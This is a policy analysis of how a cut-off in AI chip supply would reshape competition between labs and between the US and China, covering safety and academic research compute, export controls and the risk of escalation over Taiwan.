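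The lag between two labs, measured in months, can grow even when the gap in their capabilities stays the same. If the lagging lab can use the leader's methods, its effective compute stays at a quarter of the leader's throughout. Under Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how compute affects time horizons, the leader's models can always handle tasks about 1.9 times as long as the lagging lab's models can. The lag still grows from 7 months to 29, because both labs are improving more slowly and the lagging lab takes longer to make up the same difference.

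New chips would also affect the ranking of labs more during a freeze. A lab that doubles its compute in a year normally loses ground to a leader that triples, but if the leader's compute were frozen, doubling would halve the leader's compute advantage.

A lagging lab can also concentrate its compute on final training runs. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on these runs, a lab with a quarter as much compute can match them by spending 20%. It would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, but it could probably produce one model much closer to the leader's than you'd expect from its share of compute.

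### What the leading labs own and rent

Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows how long each would take to reach OpenAI's level if its compute tripled every year.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main source | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented | – |
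| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Owned by Google | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented | 4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly owned by Meta | 6 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly owned by xAI | 11 |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. The ranking has probably changed since then. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2026, which would make them roughly equal. A freeze would hold labs at the level they had reached, so the fastest-growing lab would lose the most. If deliveries had stopped at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have kept a lead of almost 50% over Anthropic, but if they stopped a year later, it might have no lead.

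DeepMind has the largest reserve, because its parent company, Google, owns far more compute than DeepMind uses. Google had around 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes some business use of DeepMind's Gemini models, and the rest is split between DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendation systems. If Google gave DeepMind a quarter of the 2.4 million H100-equivalents that DeepMind was not using, DeepMind's compute would rise by almost 40% and clearly exceed OpenAI's. But Google would have to take some of that compute from customers with contracts, including Anthropic.

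Meta could do something similar on a smaller scale. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest about half of its capacity ran the recommendation systems behind its feeds and ads. Those systems earn most of Meta's money, so Meta could not move much of that compute without losing revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rely on their contracts. A long lease at the old price would be nearly as good as owning the chips, but only until it ended. Their high revenue and willing investors would also let them outbid most other users. But some of the companies that rent them chips are also competitors. Amazon, for example, rents chips to both labs and released its own model, Ergo, in December 2026.

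Start-ups would be in the weakest position, since most of them rent small clusters on short leases and cannot pay large deposits. They could avoid the cost of training a model from scratch by building on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they would still need chips to run them. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, its weights alone would fill the memory of 14 H100s.

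### How laggards learn from leaders

Publishing is the easiest way for ideas to spread, and DeepSeek's papers spread many of its efficiency methods. But leading labs publish much less than they once did, and a shortage would give them more reason to keep a useful method secret. If the method works best on very large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for some past advances, a smaller lab would gain less from it even if it learned the method.

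In distillation, a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. A lagging lab can thus get some of the benefit of the leader's training compute for the price of the tokens. A comparison of two models suggests that such shortcuts matter a great deal. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability 3.5-fold a year, they alone would have taken nearly two years to make up that difference. Distillation probably doesn't explain all of Kimi K2.5's apparent efficiency, because GPT-5's compute is uncertain and Kimi K2.5 may do better on benchmarks than in other work.

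A cut-off would make distillation harder, because leaders short of chips would sell fewer tokens at higher prices and might reserve their best models for their own researchers. Open-weight releases might also become rarer, since a developer with a strong model could charge a lot for access while capacity was scarce. Laggards could still use models that had already been released, and those models would stay useful for longer if the leader stalled.

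### How far behind Chinese labs are

Chinese labs have had limited access to the best chips since 2022, so they are the closest real example of lasting scarcity. According to Epoch AI, their best models trailed American ones on its Capabilities Index by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

That is less than expected from their share of compute. The United States has had about seven times as much AI compute as China. In the model above, a sevenfold disadvantage puts a lab 10 months behind if it can use the leader's methods and 21 months behind if it can't. Chinese labs may have done better because of distillation, or because they put more of their compute into a few models. They also rent chips in other countries, and China's share does not include those.

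More recent estimates mostly compare open-weight with closed models, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the results are still useful. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. It also finds that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that had continued, open models would have caught up. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares release dates using another index. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

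A lag measured this way depends on when labs release their models. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days simply because 29 days had passed since its release. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that labs' scores rarely match exactly, so the result also depends on which of the leader's models an analyst uses for comparison. Raschka uses the first one to equal or exceed the laggard's score, which tends to understate the lag slightly. Private models could make the true lag longer.

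The gap is also wider for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag on tests of hacking ability. In a test by the British and American governments in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A lab can therefore be well behind the frontier and still compete for customers.

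### Where Chinese labs get their chips

Chinese labs have used domestic chips, smuggled chips, legal imports and chips rented abroad. Huawei accounted for 6% of accelerators in 2025. If it also accounted for 6% of their computing power, that would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, but the true figure is probably lower because Huawei's chips are weaker. An estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million chips had been smuggled by the end of that year, a range too wide to determine with confidence whether smuggling or domestic production has mattered more.

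Renting let Chinese labs use the best Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Malaysia.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on chip shipments, according to BIS (2026), the agency that issued it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. To make smuggling harder, it also requires licences for advanced chips going to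 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. It also tightens the checks on factories that make chips for designers without American approval.

*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company said it usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Its next major model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027.

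A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release. If Moonshot released a model every six months and nothing in between, its newest model would be three to nine months behind, or six on average. If it released one every year, its newest model would be three to 15 months behind, or nine on average. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce the average lag, but a lab with less compute would probably also start each cycle further behind.

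The delay at Z.ai is harder to attribute to chips. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told reporters that American labs' defences against distillation had already delayed it, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older model a quarter of that size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the two pressures as arriving together, so it may never be clear how much delay each caused. The Moonshot figure is a forecast from unnamed sources, made a week after the rule took effect.

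### Why this is one-sided scarcity

While China's access to chips was restricted, American labs kept adding them and producing better models for Chinese labs to study and distil. After the November rule took effect, The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A worldwide cut-off, by contrast, would leave Chinese labs with less to copy and nowhere else to rent chips.

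China's experience therefore probably makes scarcity look more manageable than it would be in a worldwide cut-off, but it may exaggerate how far a lagging lab would fall behind. Moonshot expects to lose compute while its American competitors keep growing, which widens the gap in every sense. If everyone's deliveries stopped, the lagging lab's share of compute would stay the same, and the leader's releases would slow down too.

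### If Taiwan's output stopped for everyone

A Taiwan cut-off would stop most new chips from reaching American labs, while Huawei might keep making chips. Suppose 72 of the 100 units in the running example are in the United States and 10 in China, in line with where the chips made since 2022 have gone. Huawei's 2025 output would be about 5 units on the generous estimate above.

| What happens over the two-year cut-off | United States | China | American advantage |
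|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country adds chips | 72 | 10 | 7.2 times |
| Huawei maintains its 2025 output | 72 | 20 | 3.6 times |
| Huawei doubles its output every year | 72 | 40 | 1.8 times |
| Huawei maintains its output, and American buyers receive 36 units from the pipeline | 108 | 20 | 5.4 times |
| The same, and American buyers also receive 55 units from Arizona, Samsung and Intel | 163 | 20 | about 8 times |

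If the American stock of chips stopped growing, China would overtake it in the third year if Huawei kept doubling its output, or in about 12 years if Huawei's output stayed flat. The gap therefore depends largely on how fast Huawei could expand and on whether American companies could get chips made and packaged outside Taiwan.

A large change in the compute gap would cause a smaller change in the capability gap between American and Chinese models. If both countries used the same algorithms, a sevenfold advantage in training compute would make American models' time horizons about 2.4 times as long as those of Chinese models. Halving the compute advantage would reduce the ratio to about 1.8.

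China has been preparing to do without Taiwan's chip factories. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas chip factories, including TSMC's. American labs are still becoming more dependent on Taiwan. OpenAI's first chip of its own, Jalapeño, reduces its reliance on Nvidia, but TSMC makes it, as it does Nvidia's chips.

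Huawei would find it hard to double its output every year. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because ASML has never had permission to sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines that must expose some layers several times, which is slower and tends to produce more faulty chips. Huawei's recent accelerators also contained some foreign parts. The Washington think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million logic dies from TSMC through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the supply.

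High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be an even tighter limit. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would supply fewer than 900,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. Once such stockpiles ran out, Huawei's output would depend on Chinese memory makers that have only recently begun to develop HBM. Its 2025 output therefore may not show how much China could produce alone.

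The effect on the gap would also depend on the cause of the cut-off. After an earthquake in Taiwan, China could keep buying spare parts and chemicals for its own factories. In a war, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would probably stop selling China these supplies, and its factories might be attacked. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would also shrink China's economy more than America's.

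China would be most likely to gain ground if a natural disaster or a limited blockade closed Taiwan's factories, Chinese factories kept running, and American companies failed to find other suppliers. Even then, Chinese labs would start with about a seventh of America's compute. The gains would go mainly to Chinese companies that can train on Huawei's chips. Moonshot, which depends on rented foreign hardware, might lose ground to them.

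## What scarcity would do to safety and academic research

In a shortage, researchers outside the AI labs would have to bid for chips against much richer companies, or apply for time on a public machine and wait. Safety teams inside the labs don't pay for chips themselves, but managers decide how many they get, and product and training teams want the same chips.

### What academics have to work with

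Most academics use GPUs that their university already owns, so a jump in GPU rental prices would not hurt them at first. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and only 10% had access to H100s. Two thirds rated their cluster three out of five or lower, and one respondent reported waits of up to three days. The sample was small, and recruiting through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth may have attracted people who were unhappy with their hardware.

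Access to GPUs is also very uneven. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports a survey of academic and industry language-processing researchers. Fifteen respondents, or 6.6%, had access to 85.6% of all the GPUs reported.

Compute may not be the main constraint for most researchers, though. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who cited talent more often than compute as a limit on the projects they chose. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. *Resource Democratization*, which appears to draw on the same survey, found that the main exception was researchers who already used a lot of compute. The survey predates the shortages that began in 2023, so compute might rank higher today.

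### Fixed budgets and rising prices

Some radio astronomers could not buy GPUs during the first cryptocurrency boom, and others paid far more than they had planned. Dan Werthimer, who searches for extraterrestrial life at Berkeley, told the BBC in February 2018 that his team had the money to expand its work at two observatories but that suppliers had no cards to sell. Aaron Parsons, whose group was building a radio telescope, said the price of the cards it needed had doubled. His group took the extra $32,000 or so from its contingency budget. A doubling would be harder for a university AI group to absorb, because GPUs are often its largest equipment cost.

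Harvard is considering spending about $25 million, or about $23,000 per GPU, on a cluster the size of its Kempner Institute's, which has roughly 1,100 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that server makers have been raising prices months after customers signed contracts. If prices rose 45%, Harvard's $25 million would buy only about 760 GPUs. Financial firms are paying the higher prices because the compute is so valuable to them.

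The main American programme for sharing compute with researchers, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), is tiny by industry standards. CNAS reports that Congress approved $30 million for it in fiscal year 2026, when the largest cloud companies were expected to invest about $690 billion, or $23,000 for every NAIRR dollar. At the March 2026 rent, $30 million would pay for about 1,450 H100s for a year if NAIRR bought nothing else. If rents doubled or tripled, as they might a year into a cut-off, it would pay for only 485 to 730. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. NAIRR's yearly budget would cover less than seven hours of that spending.

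Britain has invested in supercomputers for researchers, which would keep running if chip supplies were cut off, whatever happened to the price of renting compute. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation of two of them, which found that 43 universities had run 414 projects. The machines met demand at first, but signs of strain appeared once a government-backed venture fund began giving start-ups time on them. Public ownership therefore protects researchers only if the government doesn't promise the same chips to too many people.

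Nobody seems to have counted the projects that academics dropped or shrank during the 2026 shortage, and the known examples have several causes. Bede, a GPU system shared by universities in northern England, stopped offering time to outside users after its funding ended in July. Six of its eight member universities now pay to keep it running, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). Demand for Bede's newest chips exceeds capacity while its older V100s have capacity to spare, so old chips are evidently a poor substitute for some work. In Australia, overstretched supercomputers are pushing academics towards private facilities that may not suit them, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

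In one respect, a worldwide supply cut would be easier on academics than the current boom, because the gap between their compute and the labs' would stop growing.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than humans. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between quarterly budget reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying it had sometimes struggled for compute, and OpenAI disbanded it.

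The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Most of this comes from anonymous insiders, but Leike's public complaint supports it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

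Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of compute would have shrunk quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew seventeenfold in the two years after the end of 2023, so a fifth of what it had at the start would have been only 1.2% of the total by the end. The share could have been larger if "secured" included chips on order. In a supply cut, a promised fixed amount of compute would remain the same share of the lab's total, because the total would stop growing.

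### What labs have disclosed since

Anthropic published a more precise figure in September 2026, estimating that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

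Six percent is still far more compute than outside researchers have. If about 60% of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 went to research, as its spending that year suggests, safety's 6% of that research compute would be about 43,000. Harvard's Kempner cluster has 1,100 GPUs. Anthropic cautions that the 6% doesn't measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

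Labs also need compute to monitor their models, and monitoring can use more of it than the research does. OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute that work uses (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). With a fixed number of chips, a lab that monitored everything this way could do only about 83% as much other work. OpenAI accepted this overhead while it was still adding chips. It also stopped reinforcement-learning training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards. A lab whose chip deliveries had stopped might find these decisions harder to justify to investors.

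### Which safety research needs many chips

Safety research ranges from mathematics on a whiteboard to training large models, so a shortage would affect some kinds far more than others. The amounts below are rough.

| Kind of work | Compute needed | Who could continue in a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and studies of small models | None, or up to 8 GPUs for days or weeks | Nearly everyone who does it now |
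| Interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings | Enough memory to hold the model: at least 14 H100s for one with 1.1 trillion parameters | Labs, and outsiders with several connected servers who study open-weight models |
| Large-scale evaluation | Inference, which grows with the number and length of the tests | Labs, and outsiders with money for tokens or donated access |
| Training experiments | 8 H100s for about a month at 7 billion parameters, thousands of GPUs near the frontier | Mostly labs |

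Academics can do much of the work in the first row with hardware they already have. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, thousands of researchers and students adapt or run existing models, which typically takes four to eight H100s. Few need hundreds of GPUs for weeks.

Interpretability research is harder on an academic cluster because a very large model doesn't fit on one server. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents couldn't run a job across several servers. They could still study smaller models, but might miss behaviour that appears only in larger ones.

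Evaluation becomes more expensive as models improve, because evaluators need longer tasks and usually run each one several times. In a shortage, outside evaluators would pay more per token, and labs might limit how many tokens evaluators could buy, whatever the price.

Training experiments are the most vulnerable to a compute shortage. To learn whether a training method makes a model more honest, for example, researchers may have to train several versions and compare them. Khandelwal and colleagues found that pretraining one 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 32 days on eight H100s or 77 days on eight A100s, even with the most efficient settings they tested. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, according to Epoch AI. The Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's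 sources said a lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Whether safety research would lose more than capability research

If safety research depends less than capability research on large experiments, and so needs fewer chips, a freeze would slow it less. Evaluators would also have longer to examine each model before the next one. If labs made only six months' worth of normal progress during the two-year cut-off, researchers would have about four times as long to study each step.

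Safety teams would, however, have only slightly more compute for each step of progress. On the old trend, labs would use about 730 unit-years of compute for 24 months of progress, or 30 a month. In the cut-off, they would use 200 for six months of progress, or 33 a month. If safety teams kept their share, work that mainly needs people's time would benefit a great deal, and work that mainly needs chips would gain almost nothing. If their share fell by half, work that mainly needs chips would be clearly worse off.

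Safety teams could lose compute even if nobody singled them out. Suppose the lab in the earlier example, which has 100 units, gives safety research 3 of the 45 it uses for experiments. If the lab kept its largest training runs on schedule for a year, 28 units would be left for the rest of its research. Safety research would get fewer than 2 of them if its share stayed the same.

The Superalignment team's experience suggests that managers might cut safety further than that. OpenAI's managers refused the team's requests for compute while the company's supply was growing very fast, so they might give it even less if that growth stopped. But this is evidence from one team at one company, and the team's main advocate, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had lost his influence there after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute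 got worse after that dispute, although one said the problem had existed from the beginning.

A lab would gain little by cutting all its safety research. In the example, this would free 3 units for other research, an increase of about 6%. In the delay model with β at 1, that would add a little over two weeks of normal progress over the two-year cut-off. Leaders who looked at the whole budget might well decide to protect safety work. Safety work is probably more at risk when managers compare individual requests, because a product team can point to waiting customers, while a safety team may have only an uncertain research result.

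On this evidence, a shortage would probably help theory and small-model work but hurt large training experiments on safety.

### Proposed remedies

Labs could reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source is better for customers depends on how much they would benefit once the most advanced models were finished. In Gan's baseline, taking safety compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Those results depend on assumptions about how much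 safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

A reserved share also needs a clear definition, which OpenAI's pledge lacked. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs log every job, publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and let outside auditors check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. It is harder to decide what each job is for. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so a lab's safety share could look much smaller under their rules than under its own. They think robust auditing could limit errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be twice the compute Anthropic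 uses for safety research, which is perhaps 3% or 4% of its total.

For outside researchers, CNAS recommends a large increase in NAIRR's funding. More money would help academics compete for chips, but during a supply cut it would not increase the number available, and some of it would go to higher rents. The government would get more for its money by buying hardware or signing long leases before a shock. NAIRR's budget could rent 1,450 H100s, enough for about 180 to 360 researchers at a time if each used four to eight. If rents tripled, it would support only 60 to 120.

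Companies also donate computing access. When NAIRR's pilot began in 2024, Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia offered computing time and software. Companies give up more revenue by donating chips when customers are waiting than when the chips would sit idle, so donations may dwindle when researchers need them most. A promise of GPU-hours would protect researchers better than one of dollar credits, which buy less as prices rise. Outside safety researchers would also need access to the models themselves, because donated hardware doesn't let them examine the internals of a model whose weights a lab keeps private.

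## How a chip crisis could escalate competition between states

Governments would also compete for scarce chips. Unlike labs and universities, they can commandeer chips at home, cut off a rival's supply, or attack the factories and data centers that a rival depends on. How readily they would do so is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from trade disputes, wargames and comparisons with oil.

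### When governments take chips for military use

A government that expected a war might reserve accelerators for its armed forces and intelligence agencies. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the American research institute RAND in which the supply of chips from Taiwan nearly stopped. By the end, players from both government and industry wanted the US government to decide who got the chips made in American fabs.

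A rival might see such rationing as preparation for war. If the US government took a tenth of the American chips in the running example, its agencies would control about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The rival could probably learn that the government had taken the chips but not what it was using them for, and it might take similar steps as a precaution.

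But rationing takes nothing from the rival, and a government could limit the alarm by announcing how many chips it had taken and for what purpose. Rationing alone seems more likely to increase suspicion than to start a conflict.

### Acting before a lead disappears

A cut-off of chip supplies from Taiwan would erode America's lead in compute if Huawei could keep making chips. American leaders might then be tempted to act while they were still ahead, for example by sabotaging Chinese chip factories or blocking the spare parts those factories import.

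A country's response to a chip crisis would depend largely on how valuable its officials thought its lead in AI was. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches or exceeds human ability. Participants first heard that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, while those more worried about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. The scenario did not involve a loss of chips, but a shrinking lead would presumably divide real officials in the same way.

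In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that the window would close so suddenly. He argues that AI will advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment will decide who dominates. He expects this to calm leaders, though he accepts that they might act rashly if they believed one would. His expectation of a long transition looks less secure now that time horizons double in under four months. But a cut-off would slow the leading labs, and if Huawei merely maintained its 2025 output, American companies would still have more than three times China's compute after two years, which would give them little reason to rush.

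### Blaming a rival for an accident

A stoppage at TSMC could look like an attack even if it was an accident. CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes a game about this problem, with 30 players on American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams. In the game, three TSMC fabs halt production for two months, soon after a political crisis over US support for Taiwan. Engineers find corrupted code but can't tell whether the cause is a software failure or a cyberattack. The teams then choose diplomatic, military, economic and other responses over four turns. CNAS ran the game only once, in April 2021, so the result can't show how often such a crisis would escalate.

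*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (王智远, 2026) retells a CNN report of a misunderstanding that came close to a confrontation. In the spring of 2026, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

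An accident at a fab would leave states much more time to check the cause. Chips already in the pipeline would keep deliveries going for a while, and a two-month halt would put the world's stock of chips only about two months behind its trend. But investigators often take a long time to trace a cyberattack, and chip prices and political pressure would rise well before they finished.

### Whether Taiwan's factories deter war or invite it

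A government that feared a rival's lead in AI could try to deny it chips. The United States has done this to China since 2022 by restricting sales. China could do it to the United States far more abruptly, by blockading or attacking Taiwan.

Many analysts have thought that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield", because disrupting TSMC would do too much harm to both China and the United States. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the protection comes instead from TSMC's foreign suppliers. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a good reason to invade, since it could capture the fabs and run them. But the fabs depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, and China would probably lose access to all of these after an invasion.

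In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of CSET say they think Taiwan's chip industry, which was supposed to deter a Chinese attack, is becoming a reason for one. American export controls have cut China off from TSMC's best chips, so China has less to lose if the fabs stop, while America's lead in AI depends on them. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to both slow American labs and achieve unification. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that this opportunity may be temporary, because they expect American dependence on Taiwan to last until at least 2030, after which an attack might do less damage to American AI.

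Pham and Scholten's argument is strong if China wants to run the fabs, but much weaker if China only wants to stop them. A blockade could deny chips to American labs, and China wouldn't need Dutch machines to do it. Foreign suppliers might deter a blockade too, because China's own fabs import equipment and chemicals, but then the deterrent is the general damage a war would do to China.

Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing's aims in Taiwan don't depend on chips. Chinese leaders wanted the island long before large language models existed, and Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to unification. Hsiao also points to the proposal to stop Chinese companies from using TSMC, which would make little sense if China planned to capture its fabs. That is good evidence against a plan to seize the fabs, but not against a plan to shut them down, since a country that no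 longer buys from TSMC loses less if the fabs close.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will matter most to Beijing. They also list reasons it might be cautious, including China's fragile economy, doubts about its army's readiness and the possibility that its leaders regard talk of AGI as hype. The gain from an attack would also be modest, because American companies would probably keep a large advantage in compute for at least two years and a war would probably hurt China's economy more than America's.

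Chips may influence whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that TSMC's investment of about $250 billion in American plants could help draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power, and argues that protecting fabs would not justify such a war. Martin and colleagues, by contrast, think moving production out of Taiwan would make the United States and its allies more willing to support the island, because they would have less to fear from losing its chips.

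### Supply as leverage since 2022

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, then tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. China responded in 2023 by barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. It also began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States. The dispute kept growing, but both sides used only economic measures, and China invested heavily in its own chip industry.

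China's controls on rare earths had a much faster effect. In April 2025, after steep new American tariffs, China began to require licences to export seven of these metals, some of which are used in the magnets in electric motors. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. The United States restricted exports of chip-design software and jet-engine parts, and in June the two governments agreed to ease the restrictions. In July the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal over magnets.

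The truce soon broke down. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October China announced controls that would have covered some foreign products containing even tiny amounts of its rare earths, and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of that month, he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend the new measures for a year.

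The Nexperia dispute involved much simpler chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes basic components that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Dutch government took control of its major decisions in September 2025, fearing that the owner would move technology and production to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70% of the company's output, and Honda had to cut car production in North America. In November, China began to allow exports again and the Dutch government suspended its order, but Nexperia's European and Chinese units continued to dispute control of the company and wafer deliveries.

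The measures that stopped factories within weeks led to settlements within months. The American chip controls have hurt China more gradually, and that dispute is still unsettled after four years. The United States tightened the rules again in November 2026.

No party to these disputes used force, which is somewhat reassuring, but none had lost anything as important as Taiwan's entire chip output. The government applying the pressure could also end it at any time by issuing licences, which would not restore supply if a war had destroyed the fabs.

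### The oil embargo on Japan

The loss of a vital supply helped start a war in 1941. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon led to a complete oil embargo. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from America. Its reserves would last about two years in peacetime and less in a major war, and naval leaders warned that each month they waited used up fuel they would need for fighting. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began a campaign to seize South-East Asia's oil fields.

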